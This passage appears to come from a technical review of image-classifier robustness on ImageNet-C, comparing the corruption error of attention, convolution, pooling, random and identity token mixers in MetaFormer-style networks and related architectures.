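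In Taori and colleagues' study, changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicted. That result comes mostly from unaltered photographs, and none of the 204 models is a vision transformer. On corrupted images, accuracy varies a good deal among models with equal clean accuracy. Xception and Wide ResNet-101-2, two convolutional networks with standard training, reach 78.82% and 78.85% on clean images but average 51.7% and 48.2% on corrupted ones. This 3.5-point difference is two and a half times the 1.4 points between ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-S36. A matched gap of 1.8 points of mCE is thus smaller than some differences between convolutional networks.

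### Ten gaps by interpolation

Most CAFormers have no ConvFormer with exactly the same clean accuracy, but a straight line between the two nearest ConvFormers gives an estimate. Let a and m be CAFormer's clean accuracy and mCE, and let the neighbouring ConvFormers have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and mCEs m₁ and m₂. The accuracy-matched gap is then

$$G = m_1 + \frac{a-a_1}{a_2-a_1}\,(m_2-m_1) - m$$

CAFormer-S18, for example, reaches 83.6% with ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels, which is between ConvFormer-S18 (83.0%, mCE 51.7) and ConvFormer-S36 (84.1%, mCE 47.1). Linear interpolation between the two ConvFormers gives an mCE of 51.7 − (0.6/1.1) × 4.6 = 49.2 at 83.6%, which is 1.8 points above CAFormer-S18's 47.4. Of the raw 4.3-point gap between the S18 models, a ConvFormer large enough to match CAFormer-S18's clean accuracy could therefore close 2.5 points, leaving 1.8.

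This calculation is possible for ten of the sixteen CAFormers. The other six are more accurate than every ConvFormer with the same training data and resolution, so estimating their gap would require guessing how the ConvFormer curve continues. For CAFormer-B36 trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels, extending the last segment of the curve gives a gap of 3.2 points, while extending it with the slope of the first segment gives 0.8.

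The interpolated values and matched gaps below are calculations from the scores that Yu and colleagues published, not results that they reported.

| Training data, pixels | CAFormer | Clean accuracy | ConvFormers used | ConvFormer mCE at that accuracy | CAFormer mCE | Matched gap | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 | S18 | 83.6% | S18, S36 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, 224 | S36 | 84.5% | M36 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
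| ImageNet-1K, 384 | S18 | 85.0% | S18, S36 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 | S36 | 85.7% | B36 | 48.1 | 42.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 224 | S18 | 84.1% | S18, S36 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 224 | S36 | 85.8% | S36, M36 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 224 | M36 | 86.6% | M36, B36 | 36.5 | 35.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 384 | S18 | 85.4% | S18, S36 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
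| With ImageNet-21K, 384 | S36 | 86.9% | M36 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 384 | M36 | 87.5% | M36, B36 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

All ten gaps favour CAFormer when the models are matched on clean accuracy. The gaps average 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 before matching, so a little over 40% of the raw advantage is associated with higher clean accuracy. This share is largest, at about 60%, for the pre-trained models at 224 pixels.

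For CAFormer-S36 at 384 pixels with ImageNet-1K training, matching on clean accuracy increases the mCE gap from 5.0 to 5.4 points. The ConvFormer with equal clean accuracy is B36, which has 100 million parameters and a higher mCE than ConvFormer-S36. The 5.4 points therefore partly reflect how badly the large ConvFormers do on corrupted images at this resolution. The pre-trained models show the effect of resolution more clearly because their mCE falls steadily as clean accuracy rises. Their matched gaps roughly double between 224 and 384 pixels, so a larger lead in clean accuracy does not explain the wider raw gap at 384 pixels.

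The polynomial networks of Wang and colleagues provide two more estimates. At equal clean accuracy, the attention hybrid APolyNeXt-S has an mCE 1.2 points lower than the convolutional CPolyNeXt, while APolyNeXt-B's is 0.2 points higher. Before adjusting for clean accuracy, the hybrids' mCE was lower by 2.9 and 1.8 points, so most of attention's advantage in this second pair of families is associated with its higher clean accuracy. The APolyNeXt-B estimate is imprecise because CPolyNeXt's mCE drops by 2.0 points between two sizes that differ by only 0.2 points in clean accuracy, so rounding alone could move the estimate by a point.

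### Is a straight line good enough?

Interpolation makes sense only if corruption error follows clean accuracy fairly closely within a family. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of relation with more than 3,000 trained models. On many changed test sets, accuracy was almost exactly linear in clean accuracy when both were on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale.

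They also proved that such a line appears in a simple case with two classes of normally distributed data. Suppose the change in the data multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread within each class by γ. With many dimensions, the accuracies of a linear classifier then satisfy approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

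where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Different classifiers lie on the same line because α and γ describe the data, not the classifier.

Added noise can break this relation if it changes the shape of the data's spread as well as its size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Miller and colleagues found that a line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy under ordinary Gaussian noise. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93%. They also found that every corruption follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, which makes interpolation more plausible here. But a close fit across many networks does not guarantee that accuracy follows a straight line between two particular ConvFormers.

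Pre-training can also change the relationship between clean accuracy and mCE, so the calculation has to keep pre-trained models separate from those trained only on ImageNet-1K. At 84.8% clean accuracy and 224 pixels, the ConvFormer trained only on ImageNet-1K has an mCE of 46.3, while interpolation gives 43.3 for a pre-trained ConvFormer. Mixing the two groups would introduce an error larger than most of the mCE differences between models at equal clean accuracy.

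Four ConvFormers per group make a rough curve, but the results do not depend much on how one draws it:

- Putting clean accuracy on a logit scale changes no gap by more than about 0.05 points, because neighbouring models are so close together.
- Fitting one straight line to all four ConvFormers in a group changes the gaps by at most about 0.4 points, and by less than 0.1 for the pre-trained models.
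- Interpolating between CAFormers at the accuracy of each ConvFormer brings in the large CAFormers that the first method leaves out. It gives twelve gaps, all in CAFormer's favour, of 1.0 to 5.4 points.

Rounding matters more, because Yu and colleagues give clean accuracy to one decimal. A rounding error of 0.05 points shifts the expected mCE by about 0.2 where the ConvFormer curve is steep. If all the rounding errors favoured CAFormer, the smallest gap in the table would shrink from 1.0 to about 0.5.

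### Variation between training runs

Chance differences between training runs are probably a bigger source of uncertainty than rounding. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in random seed. Their clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.11 points. At the highest corruption severity, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.3 points for brightness, 0.7 for motion blur, 0.8 for contrast and 2.4 for pixelation. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted images, so matching models on clean accuracy does not remove this variation.

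If the four corruptions are typical of all fifteen and vary independently, these figures imply that one network's mCE has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. An interpolated gap has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, because it also includes the variation of the neighbouring ConvFormers and of every clean accuracy in the formula. These estimates are rough, since ConvFormer and CAFormer may vary more or less than ResNet-50, and the lower severities may behave differently. They suggest that chance could easily produce a single gap of 1.0 to 1.3 points, but is less likely to produce one of 1.8 and very unlikely to produce one of 5.4.

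The agreement among the ten gaps adds some confidence, but less than ten separate experiments would, because the gaps involve only five initial CAFormer training runs and several use the same ConvFormers. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) addresses the same problem in medical imaging by adding seed variation to the statistical comparison, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better. The three gaps for pre-trained models at 224 pixels would be the least likely to meet such a standard.

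### The dispute over adjusting for clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, a separate factor that distorts the comparison. That label suits a study of unrelated networks, some larger or better trained than others. When only the token mixer is changed, however, that change may be what makes clean accuracy differ. Attention would then cause both the higher clean accuracy and the lower mCE, and adjusting for clean accuracy would remove part of attention's effect.

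If attention improves accuracy on both sharp and foggy photographs by helping a network combine distant parts of an object, then the whole raw gap of 4.3 points at S18 would be an effect of attention, and the matched gap of 1.8 points would leave out more than half of it. Someone who wants fewer errors on foggy photographs would count the whole reduction, even though the same change also reduced errors on sharp ones.

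Adjusting for clean accuracy is defensible because the matched gap measures something different from the raw gap. The raw gap estimates how much mCE falls when attention replaces convolution at a fixed model size. The matched gap estimates how much of that advantage would remain if the ConvFormer were enlarged until it was equally accurate on clean images. If the matched gap were zero, attention would still be useful, but it would lower corruption error only as much as enlarging the ConvFormer to the same clean accuracy would.

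Matching models on clean accuracy also fails to isolate any effect attention has on corrupted images beyond its effect on clean accuracy, because the matched ConvFormer is larger. The matched gap understates attention's contribution if larger ConvFormers resist corruption better than their clean accuracy predicts, and overstates it if they resist corruption worse, as the large ConvFormers seem to do at 384 pixels. Testing CAFormer-S18 at intermediate points of its training and comparing it with ConvFormer-S18 when both have the same clean accuracy would avoid this problem, but the two networks would then be at different stages of training.

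Adjusting for clean accuracy may also remove the effect of the optimiser, which differs between ConvFormer and CAFormer. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimisation settings on CIFAR-10, the models moved along the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. If the optimiser works that way on ImageNet-C, any benefit CAFormer gets from LAMB also raises its clean accuracy, and matching removes that benefit from the gap. This evidence is indirect, and in the same study the strength of weight decay, a form of regularisation, did change the relation for pre-trained models fine-tuned on wildlife photographs.

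Taori and colleagues use both effective robustness, which adjusts for clean accuracy, and relative robustness, which is the unadjusted change in accuracy on the changed images after an intervention. They want both to be positive, because a method can raise effective robustness while making a network less accurate on clean and changed images alike. By the corresponding measures in mCE, CAFormer meets both criteria in all ten comparisons, with the smallest margins in the pre-trained models at 224 pixels.

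## What is known about pooling, random mixing and identity under corruption

Yu and colleagues report ImageNet-C results for ConvFormer and CAFormer but for none of their other models. They give clean accuracy but no mCE for the models that use pooling, random mixing or identity.

### Clean accuracy of the basic mixers

In a 2021 ablation, Yu and colleagues replaced the token mixer of PoolFormer-S12. One variant has a single learned matrix layer in its last stages that combines all positions with the same weights for every image. Random mixing uses the same kind of layer but leaves the matrix untrained.

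| Token mixer | Parameters (millions) | Compute (billion multiply-adds) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 11.9 | 1.8 | 74.3% |
| Random matrix in all stages | 11.9, plus 21 frozen | 3.3 | 75.8% |
| Pooling, 3 × 3 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2% |
| Pooling, 5 × 5 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2% |
| Pooling, 7 × 7 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.1% |
| Pooling, 9 × 9 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 76.8% |
| Depthwise convolution | 11.9 | 1.8 | 78.1% |
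| Pooling, then a learned matrix in the last stage | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.5% |
| Pooling, then learned matrices in the last two stages | 12.2 | 1.9 | 77.9% |
| Pooling, then attention in the last stage | 14.0 | 1.9 | 78.3% |
| Pooling, then attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 2.5 | 81.0% |

Replacing identity with depthwise convolution raises accuracy by 3.8 points and barely changes the number of trainable weights. Using attention in the last two stages of the pooling model also raises accuracy by 3.8 points. Most of this gain comes from the six blocks of stage 3, because attention in stage 4 alone adds only 1.1 points.

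The next table gives the results of the 2022 series, with the original PoolFormer in the last column for comparison.

| Size | Trainable parameters (millions) | IdentityFormer | RandFormer | PoolFormerV2 | PoolFormer (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S12 | 11.9 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| S24 | 21.3 | 78.2% | 78.8% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| S36 | 30.8 | 79.3% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| M36 | 56.1 | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
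| M48 | 73.3 | 80.4% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 82.5% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that PoolFormerV2 beats RandFormer because pooling favours nearby tokens. Another reason could be that RandFormer has no mixer in its first two stages. The 2021 ablation counts against this second explanation, at least at the smallest size, because it used random matrices in all four stages and pooling still led by 1.4 points. PoolFormerV2-S12 has the same lead over RandFormer-S12.

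The accuracy IdentityFormer loses by omitting the mixer can also depend on model size. At S12, it beats a ResNet-18 trained with a modern recipe by 4.0 points, although the ResNet uses learned 3 × 3 filters throughout. At M48, it is 1.4 points behind a ResNet-152 trained the same way. Comparing mixers under corruption at only one size could therefore be misleading.

### Outside tests

Nobody seems to have published ImageNet-C results for PoolFormer, PoolFormerV2, IdentityFormer or RandFormer. MindCV's *PoolFormer*, a page from an open-source library of vision models, lists a clean accuracy of 77.33% for an independently retrained PoolFormer-S12, close to the original 77.2%.

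Scores on other unusual images should be available from timm, a library of image models. According to Hugging Face's *Results*, timm's result files contain scores on ordinary and out-of-distribution test sets for all its models with pretrained weights. A list of timm models by the Hugging Face user narugo1992 includes PoolFormer-S12 and PoolFormerV2-S12, so both should have entries. In an update on 31 October 2025, the maintainers added new models and checked the results across several software versions, according to the release notes in Hugging Face's *timm documentation*.

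Those files contain no ImageNet-C results, so they cannot settle the question about corruption. OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of the description that accompanies the files, lists five additions to the standard validation set: the corrected Real Labels, the newer validation set ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. For the last two, timm compares a model's score with its accuracy on clean photographs of the same 200 classes, because the drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a raw score.

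A proper corruption test would need little computation, since Yu and colleagues released their code and models. Running all fifteen basic-mixer models from 2022 on the 3.75 million ImageNet-C images would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, less than a quarter of what the forward passes alone take in one 300-epoch training run of ConvFormer-S18.

### Fixed random filters in ResNet and ConvMixer

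The closest evidence on random mixing and robustness comes from a different kind of network. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested how much a network loses when training leaves its spatial filters at their random starting values. They split every convolution in a ResNet into a depthwise and a pointwise part. Each input channel received nine depthwise filters. With c_in input channels, c_out output channels and d filters of k × k per input channel, the split layer has

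$$p = c_{\text{in}}k^2d + c_{\text{in}}\,d\,c_{\text{out}}$$

weights. With k = 3 and d = 9, the pointwise part alone has 9·c_in·c_out weights, as many as the ordinary 3 × 3 convolution that it replaces. The frozen network can therefore train as many weights as the original.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, networks with only their pointwise weights trained performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, while those with only their depthwise filters trained did far worse. The gap between fully trained and frozen-filter ResNets shrank as the networks got wider. ConvMixer, a convolutional network with a MetaFormer-like block, gave similar results even when its first layer also stayed at random values.

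Among fixed filters, accuracy was highest when every channel had its own random filters. It dropped considerably when all channels shared the same nine, fell further with box filters, which average a neighbourhood equally, and collapsed with identity filters. Cazenavette and colleagues explain that varied random filters respond to many spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture, and the trained pointwise layers select the useful responses. Nine identical box filters give the pointwise layer nine copies of one response.

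These results are consistent with the MetaFormer ablation only if we account for differences in design. Identity filters probably fail so badly in the ResNet because every convolution was split, including those that shrink the grid. As a result, no layer combines neighbouring pixels before the final average. IdentityFormer avoids this problem because it keeps ordinary convolutions between its stages.

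RandFormer's mixer computes nearly the same plain average in every channel, which makes it very different from the random filters that worked well. Based on the ResNet evidence, a separate random filter for each channel might be a stronger mixer, so RandFormer's accuracy may understate what fixed random weights can do.

Cazenavette and colleagues did test robustness, but against adversarial attacks, not common corruptions. The simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image x with label y to

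$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}(x,y)}{\partial x}\right)$$

where the derivative of the network's loss 𝓕 gives the direction in which each pixel should change to make the error worse. The stronger attack repeats the step twice. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255, ResNets with frozen random filters resisted both attacks better than fully trained ones. The advantage disappeared when the team included attacked images in training.

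Smoothing the random filters of a ConvMixer made it even more resistant, raising accuracy under the strongest attack by over 25% in relative terms with no loss on clean images. Learned filters are also smooth but were more vulnerable, so smoothness cannot be the whole explanation. The team suggests that learned filters may rely on statistical shortcuts in the training images.

If so, learned filters could also be fragile under ordinary noise, and fixed mixers could have a lower mCE than their clean accuracy suggests. That inference needs its own evidence, because the noise in ImageNet-C is not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, and most of the benchmark's corruptions are not noise.

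Cazenavette and colleagues also trained networks to restore images after a fixed shuffling of their pixels, and frozen-filter models did nearly as well as fully trained ones. The networks trained on the same shuffling they had to undo, so this is not a corruption test either.

### What clean accuracy alone would suggest

Without measurements, clean accuracy offers a rough way to guess the mCE of the basic mixers. Between ConvFormer-S18 and ConvFormer-B36, trained on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels, accuracy rises by 1.8 points and mCE falls by 5.4, or 3.0 points of mCE per point of accuracy. PoolFormerV2-M48 is 2.2 points more accurate than IdentityFormer-M48. At the same rate, its mCE would be lower by

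$$2.2 \times \frac{51.7-46.3}{84.8-83.0} = 6.6$$

or about 7 points. This is an extrapolation, and it is weak for several reasons.

The rate falls along the ConvFormer curve, from 4.2 between S18 and S36 to 1.5 between S36 and M36 and 0.7 between M36 and B36. Depending on which rate is used, the estimate would be between 1.5 and 9.2 points. All fifteen basic-mixer models are less accurate than ConvFormer-S18, so they lie beyond the end of the curve. The steepest segment is the nearest to them, which may favour the higher figure, but three segments are too few to establish a trend.

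Other families show that it is reasonable to assume mCE falls by about 3 points per point of clean accuracy at lower accuracies. The attention networks that Tian and colleagues tested have clean accuracies of 72% to 84%, and the rate within each family is between 2.1 and 3.8. If IdentityFormer and PoolFormerV2 behave like two sizes of one family, this range narrows the estimate to between 4.7 and 8.3 points.

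The main problem with inferring mCE from clean accuracy here is that the models have the same size and different mixers, rather than being two sizes of one family. Networks with different designs can have very different mCEs at similar clean accuracy, as DeiT-S and PVTv1-S do. Even within a family, higher clean accuracy can come with a higher mCE. Swin-B is 0.5 points more accurate than Swin-S on clean images, but its mCE is 1.7 points higher.

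The rule also fails for the swap between ConvFormer and CAFormer. For the ImageNet-1K models at 224 pixels, it predicts an average mCE gap of 1.8 points, half the measured 3.6. If the rule underestimates the gap between identity and pooling by the same factor, that gap would be about 13 points instead of 7. The rule could just as easily overestimate it, because the ConvFormer results don't show how pooling affects error on corrupted images.

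The estimate of 7 points assumes that the mixer affects corruption error only by making the network generally better or worse. It is most useful as a reference value for a future measurement.

### What each step of the series could isolate

The 2021 ablation is well suited to this measurement because successive variants add roughly one mixer property at a time. The last column below applies the rate of 3 points of mCE per point of clean accuracy.

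| Step in the 12-block model | Property added | Change in clean accuracy | Change in mCE from clean accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity to random matrix | Any mixing in the blocks | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| Random matrix to pooling | Locality | +1.4 | −4.2 |
| Pooling to depthwise convolution | Learned local weights | +0.9 | −2.7 |
| Learned matrices to attention, last two stages | Weights that depend on the image | +3.1 | −9.3 |

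Replacing identity with random mixing gives each token a nearly noise-free summary of the whole grid. The network could use this summary to detect and correct for corruption that affects the entire image, such as fog or low contrast. If so, mCE should fall by more than 4.5 points.

But random mixing also spreads local damage, so frost over one corner of a photograph would affect every token. In IdentityFormer, the frost reaches distant tokens only through the normalisation statistics until the final average. Random mixing might therefore help less than its clean accuracy suggests, or even do harm. Separate scores for fog and frost would help decide between these accounts, while a single mCE could hide two opposite effects.

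Replacing the random matrix with pooling tests the effect of locality. Local averaging might suppress noise while keeping the broad layout of the image, which would especially reduce error on the three noise corruptions. However, blur makes neighbouring tokens more alike, which weakens the local differences that pooling outputs, before normalisation rescales them. A network that relies on these differences could do comparatively badly on the four blurs.

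Changing the pooling window size tests the effect of averaging more cleanly than any swap between mixers. PoolFormer-S12 has nearly the same clean accuracy with 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 windows, so general accuracy could hardly explain a sizeable difference in mCE among these models. If wider averaging protects against noise, the 7 × 7 model should make fewer errors on noisy images. If the residual connection and the trained scaling cancel most of the smoothing, the three models should score about the same.

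The step from pooling to depthwise convolution may be the most informative, because the predictions for it differ in sign. Judging by clean accuracy, mCE should fall by about 2.7 points. The attacks on ResNets and ConvMixers suggest that it might rise, since learned spatial filters were more fragile there than fixed ones. The comparison is also well controlled, because the depthwise filters bring no extra channel mixing, unlike ConvFormer's mixer, and if they are 3 × 3, they add only about 30,000 weights to a network of 11.9 million. If mCE rises while clean accuracy improves, the cause is almost certainly the learned spatial weights or chance variation between training runs.

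In the last two stages, attention and learned matrices both mix tokens globally and are both trained. Only attention has image-dependent weights, but it also adds 4.3 million parameters and mixes channels. Its 3.1-point gain in clean accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to image-dependent weights alone, and neither could a difference in mCE.

If attention helps by drawing less on damaged tokens, its advantage should be largest when the damage is uneven, because the network then has better tokens to draw on. Snow covers some parts of an image more than others, and zoom blur leaves the centre sharper than the edges, while Gaussian noise affects all tokens in much the same way. Benz and colleagues found that Vision Transformers outperformed convolutional networks by a larger margin on snow and zoom blur than on Gaussian noise. This fits the prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because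 the networks differed in much besides attention. If damage instead distorts the attention weights, the advantage should shrink as severity increases.

CAFormer uses attention in its last two stages where ConvFormer uses a depthwise filter, which changes both the mixer's reach and whether its weights depend on the image. The measured gap between the two models therefore can't show which change is responsible. Replacing the filter in those stages of ConvFormer with a learned matrix would separate the two effects, because the matrix has global reach but applies the same weights to every image. If the resulting model's mCE were close to CAFormer's, global reach would be enough to explain most of the gap. If it stayed close to ConvFormer's, image-dependent weights would be the more likely cause.

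## How far changes outside the mixer move corruption error

Replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages lowers mCE by 2.4 to 4.3 points in the models trained only on ImageNet-1K. A bigger model, more training images, a different channel MLP or a different first layer can also lower mCE, and some of these changes lower it by more. All mCE figures here and below are for 224-pixel images.

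### Model size and pre-training

From S18 to B36, ConvFormer grows from 27 to 100 million parameters and its mCE falls 5.4 points, from 51.7 to 46.3. CAFormer's mCE falls 4.8 points, from 47.4 to 42.6. Nearly quadrupling the parameters therefore lowers mCE only slightly more than changing the mixer does.

Most of ConvFormer's improvement with size comes from depth. S18 and S36 have the same channel widths, but S36 has 36 blocks instead of 18, and its mCE is 4.6 points lower. M36 and B36 also have 36 blocks, but with wider channels. Going from S36 to B36 adds 60 million parameters and lowers mCE by only another 0.8 points. In CAFormer, depth and width contribute more evenly (2.7 and 2.1 points). These comparisons don't fully isolate depth and width, because Yu and colleagues also raised the stochastic depth rate with model size and gave only the larger CAFormers head dropout.

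The poor return from width may be a matter of too little training data. With ImageNet-21K pre-training, going from S18 to B36 lowers mCE by 12.5 points in ConvFormer and 13.0 in CAFormer, more than twice as much as without it. Equally, pre-training helps large models far more than small ones:

| Size | ConvFormer, mCE without and with pre-training | Fall | CAFormer, mCE without and with pre-training | Fall |
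|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 51.7 / 47.5 | 4.2 | 47.4 / 44.8 | 2.6 |
| S36 | 47.1 / 41.0 | 6.1 | 44.7 / 38.5 | 6.2 |
| M36 | 46.5 / 38.4 | 8.1 | 42.6 / 35.2 | 7.4 |
| B36 | 46.3 / 35.0 | 11.3 | 42.6 / 31.8 | 10.8 |

Pre-training ConvFormer-S18 on roughly eleven times as many images lowers its corruption error by 4.2 points, almost the same as the 4.3 points from attention at that size. At B36, pre-training lowers the error about three times as much as attention does.

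Pre-training also makes training longer. Ninety epochs on 14 million images is about 1.3 billion image presentations, compared with 0.4 billion for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K, so the gain combines the effects of more varied data and more training. The pre-trained models then had 30 epochs of fine-tuning with averaged weights and without Mixup or CutMix. This fine-tuning is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the ImageNet-1K models went through a similar phase when they moved to 384 pixels, and their mCE changed by at most 2.0 points in either direction.

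### ConvNeXt and Swin

ConvNeXt and ConvFormer both move information between positions with 7 × 7 depthwise filters, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the design affects corruption error.

| Pair | Parameters (millions) | ConvFormer's lead in mCE, ImageNet-1K | ConvFormer's lead in mCE, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T and ConvFormer-S18 | 29 / 27 | 1.5 (53.2 / 51.7) | 4.8 (52.3 / 47.5) |
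| ConvNeXt-S and ConvFormer-S36 | 50 / 40 | 4.1 (51.2 / 47.1) | 4.6 (45.6 / 41.0) |
| ConvNeXt-B and ConvFormer-M36 | 89 / 57 | 0.3 (46.8 / 46.5) | 3.5 (41.9 / 38.4) |
| ConvNeXt-L and ConvFormer-B36 | 198 / 100 | 0.3 (46.6 / 46.3) | 3.3 (38.3 / 35.0) |

ConvFormer is the smaller model in all eight comparisons, yet it has the lower mCE in each. The difference is about as large as the mixer effect in five comparisons and close to zero in two.

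A ConvNeXt block has a single residual connection around one sequence of layers: the depthwise filter, normalisation, a pointwise layer that widens each token fourfold, a GELU activation, and a pointwise layer that narrows the token again. ConvFormer has two residual connections, applies its filter after widening the tokens, and uses StarReLU. ConvNeXt's first layer cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 squares, whereas ConvFormer's 7 × 7 squares overlap. ConvNeXt-T has the same number of blocks per stage as ConvFormer-S18 but starts with wider tokens (96 channels against 64). At the next size, the ratio of blocks across the stages also differs, at 1:1:9:1 in ConvNeXt and 1:4:6:1 in ConvFormer. Because the models differ in so many ways, the 4.1 points at that size cannot be credited to any one difference.

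Liu and colleagues changed a ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T step by step, with three random seeds per step, but they reported only clean accuracy for these steps. The largest gain came from the new training recipe, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% before they changed the architecture.

Knowing that a network uses attention does little to predict its corruption error. Swin-T and CAFormer-S18 both use attention, but their mCEs are 62.0 and 47.4. This 14.6-point difference is more than three times the gap between CAFormer-S18 and ConvFormer-S18. Some of it comes from the mixer, since Swin uses windowed attention in all four stages and CAFormer uses global attention only in the last two. The networks also differ in first layer, depth, width, activation function and optimiser, and CAFormer-S18 is 2.3 points more accurate on clean images.

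### Channel attention in place of the channel MLP

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, kept self-attention as the token mixer and redesigned the second half of the block. They call the result a fully attentional network, or FAN. It multiplies each channel of the MLP's output by a weight that depends on the whole image:

$$\text{ECA}(Z) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{W_Q'\,\sigma(Z)\,\sigma(\bar Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \odot \text{MLP}(Z)$$

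Here Z has one row per channel and one column for each of the n tokens. The calculation of this efficient channel attention (ECA) has four steps:

1. Averaging over the channels at each position gives Z̄, a rough map of the image with n numbers.
2. The softmax σ turns each channel, and Z̄ itself, into a map of where its values are largest.
3. The trained matrix W_Q′ recombines the channel maps, and multiplying them by the average map gives one score per channel.
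4. The sigmoid converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1.

A channel gets more weight when its recombined map agrees with the average map. This weight depends on every position, so FAN passes some information between tokens in the half of the block that normally passes none.

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions at about the size of DeiT-S. Channel self-attention compares every channel with every other, and squeeze-and-excitation, an older method, computes the weights from each channel's average over the image.

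| Channel processing | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP (ViT-S) | 79.9% | 56.2 |
| Channel self-attention | 81.3% | 51.4 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2% | 50.0 |
| Efficient channel attention | 82.5% | 47.7 |

The total fall is 8.5 points, about twice the largest mixer gap at this resolution without pre-training. Channel attention may not deserve all of it. The finished FAN has 28 million parameters and the ViT-S has 22 million, and for comparisons with other leading networks the team also put a depthwise convolution inside the MLP. The differences among the three kinds of channel attention are a better guide, and they still span 3.7 points. In a separate test, the team added the FAN design to Swin-T and kept its window attention, which lowered mCE from 59.6 to 54.5. (Their figure for Swin-T is 2.4 points below the 62.0 that Yu and colleagues list.)

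In the same paper, DeiT's training recipe lowered the mCE of a ViT-S by 6.4 points, from 63.5 to 57.1, with no change to the architecture. The recipe lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 by 7.0 points, from 76.7 to 69.7. Adding squeeze-and-excitation lowered it by another 6.6 points, and changing how the network shrinks the grid lowered it by 1.5 more. However, the split of the improvement between the recipe and squeeze-and-excitation is doubtful. The step-by-step table gives the ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe 43.9% accuracy on corrupted images, but the paper's main comparison lists a ResNet-50 with the same 79% clean accuracy at 50.6%.

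### The argument that self-attention promotes robustness

Zhou and colleagues believe that self-attention makes networks robust by grouping tokens that belong together. They measured the similarity between all pairs of tokens in each layer and used the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to estimate the number of groups. In a ViT-S, this number fell over the middle layers. When they fed in Gaussian noise, the noise in the features shrank over the same layers. In a ResNet-50, the noise shrank mainly where the feature grid got smaller and stayed level across the ordinary convolution blocks.

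They explain the pattern with the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data without losing what matters:

$$\min_{f(Z|X)}\; I(X,Z) - I(Z,X')$$

X is the noisy input, X′ is the clean signal behind it, and Z is the output. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the first term penalises copying the noisy input and the second rewards keeping the clean signal. If the groups are normally distributed with the same spread, one step of an iterative solution has the form of self-attention. The step compares tokens with the group centres, applies a softmax and averages similar tokens. On this account, each further attention layer repeats the step and removes more noise.

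The derivation shows that attention can perform such a step with suitable weights, but it doesn't show that training finds those weights or that convolution can't reach a similar result another way. The experiment with Gaussian noise is relevant only to the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The direct comparison of architectures supports the team's view more than the theory does. The ViT-S and the ResNet-50 both used DeiT's recipe, and the ResNet-50 also had the improvements described above. The ViT-S had an mCE of 56.2 and the ResNet-50 61.6, at nearly equal clean accuracy (79.9% and 80.2%). The 5.4-point gap reflects attention together with every other difference between a transformer and a ResNet, including the first layer, the normalisation and the layout of the stages.

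The evidence from comparisons with ConvNeXt is weaker. Zhou and colleagues write that DeiT-S, with 24% fewer parameters, is more robust than ConvNeXt-T, but it is more robust only by their retention rate, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones (72.7% for DeiT-S and 72.0% for ConvNeXt-T). ConvNeXt-T classifies more corrupted images correctly (59.1% against 58.1%).

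FAN and CAFormer have similar corruption error. FAN's mCE is 47.7, 44.4 and 43.3 at its three larger sizes, compared with 47.4, 44.7 and 42.6 for CAFormer-S18, S36 and M36. FAN is about one point less accurate on clean images at each size, so less of its low mCE is due to general accuracy.

### Networks without activation functions

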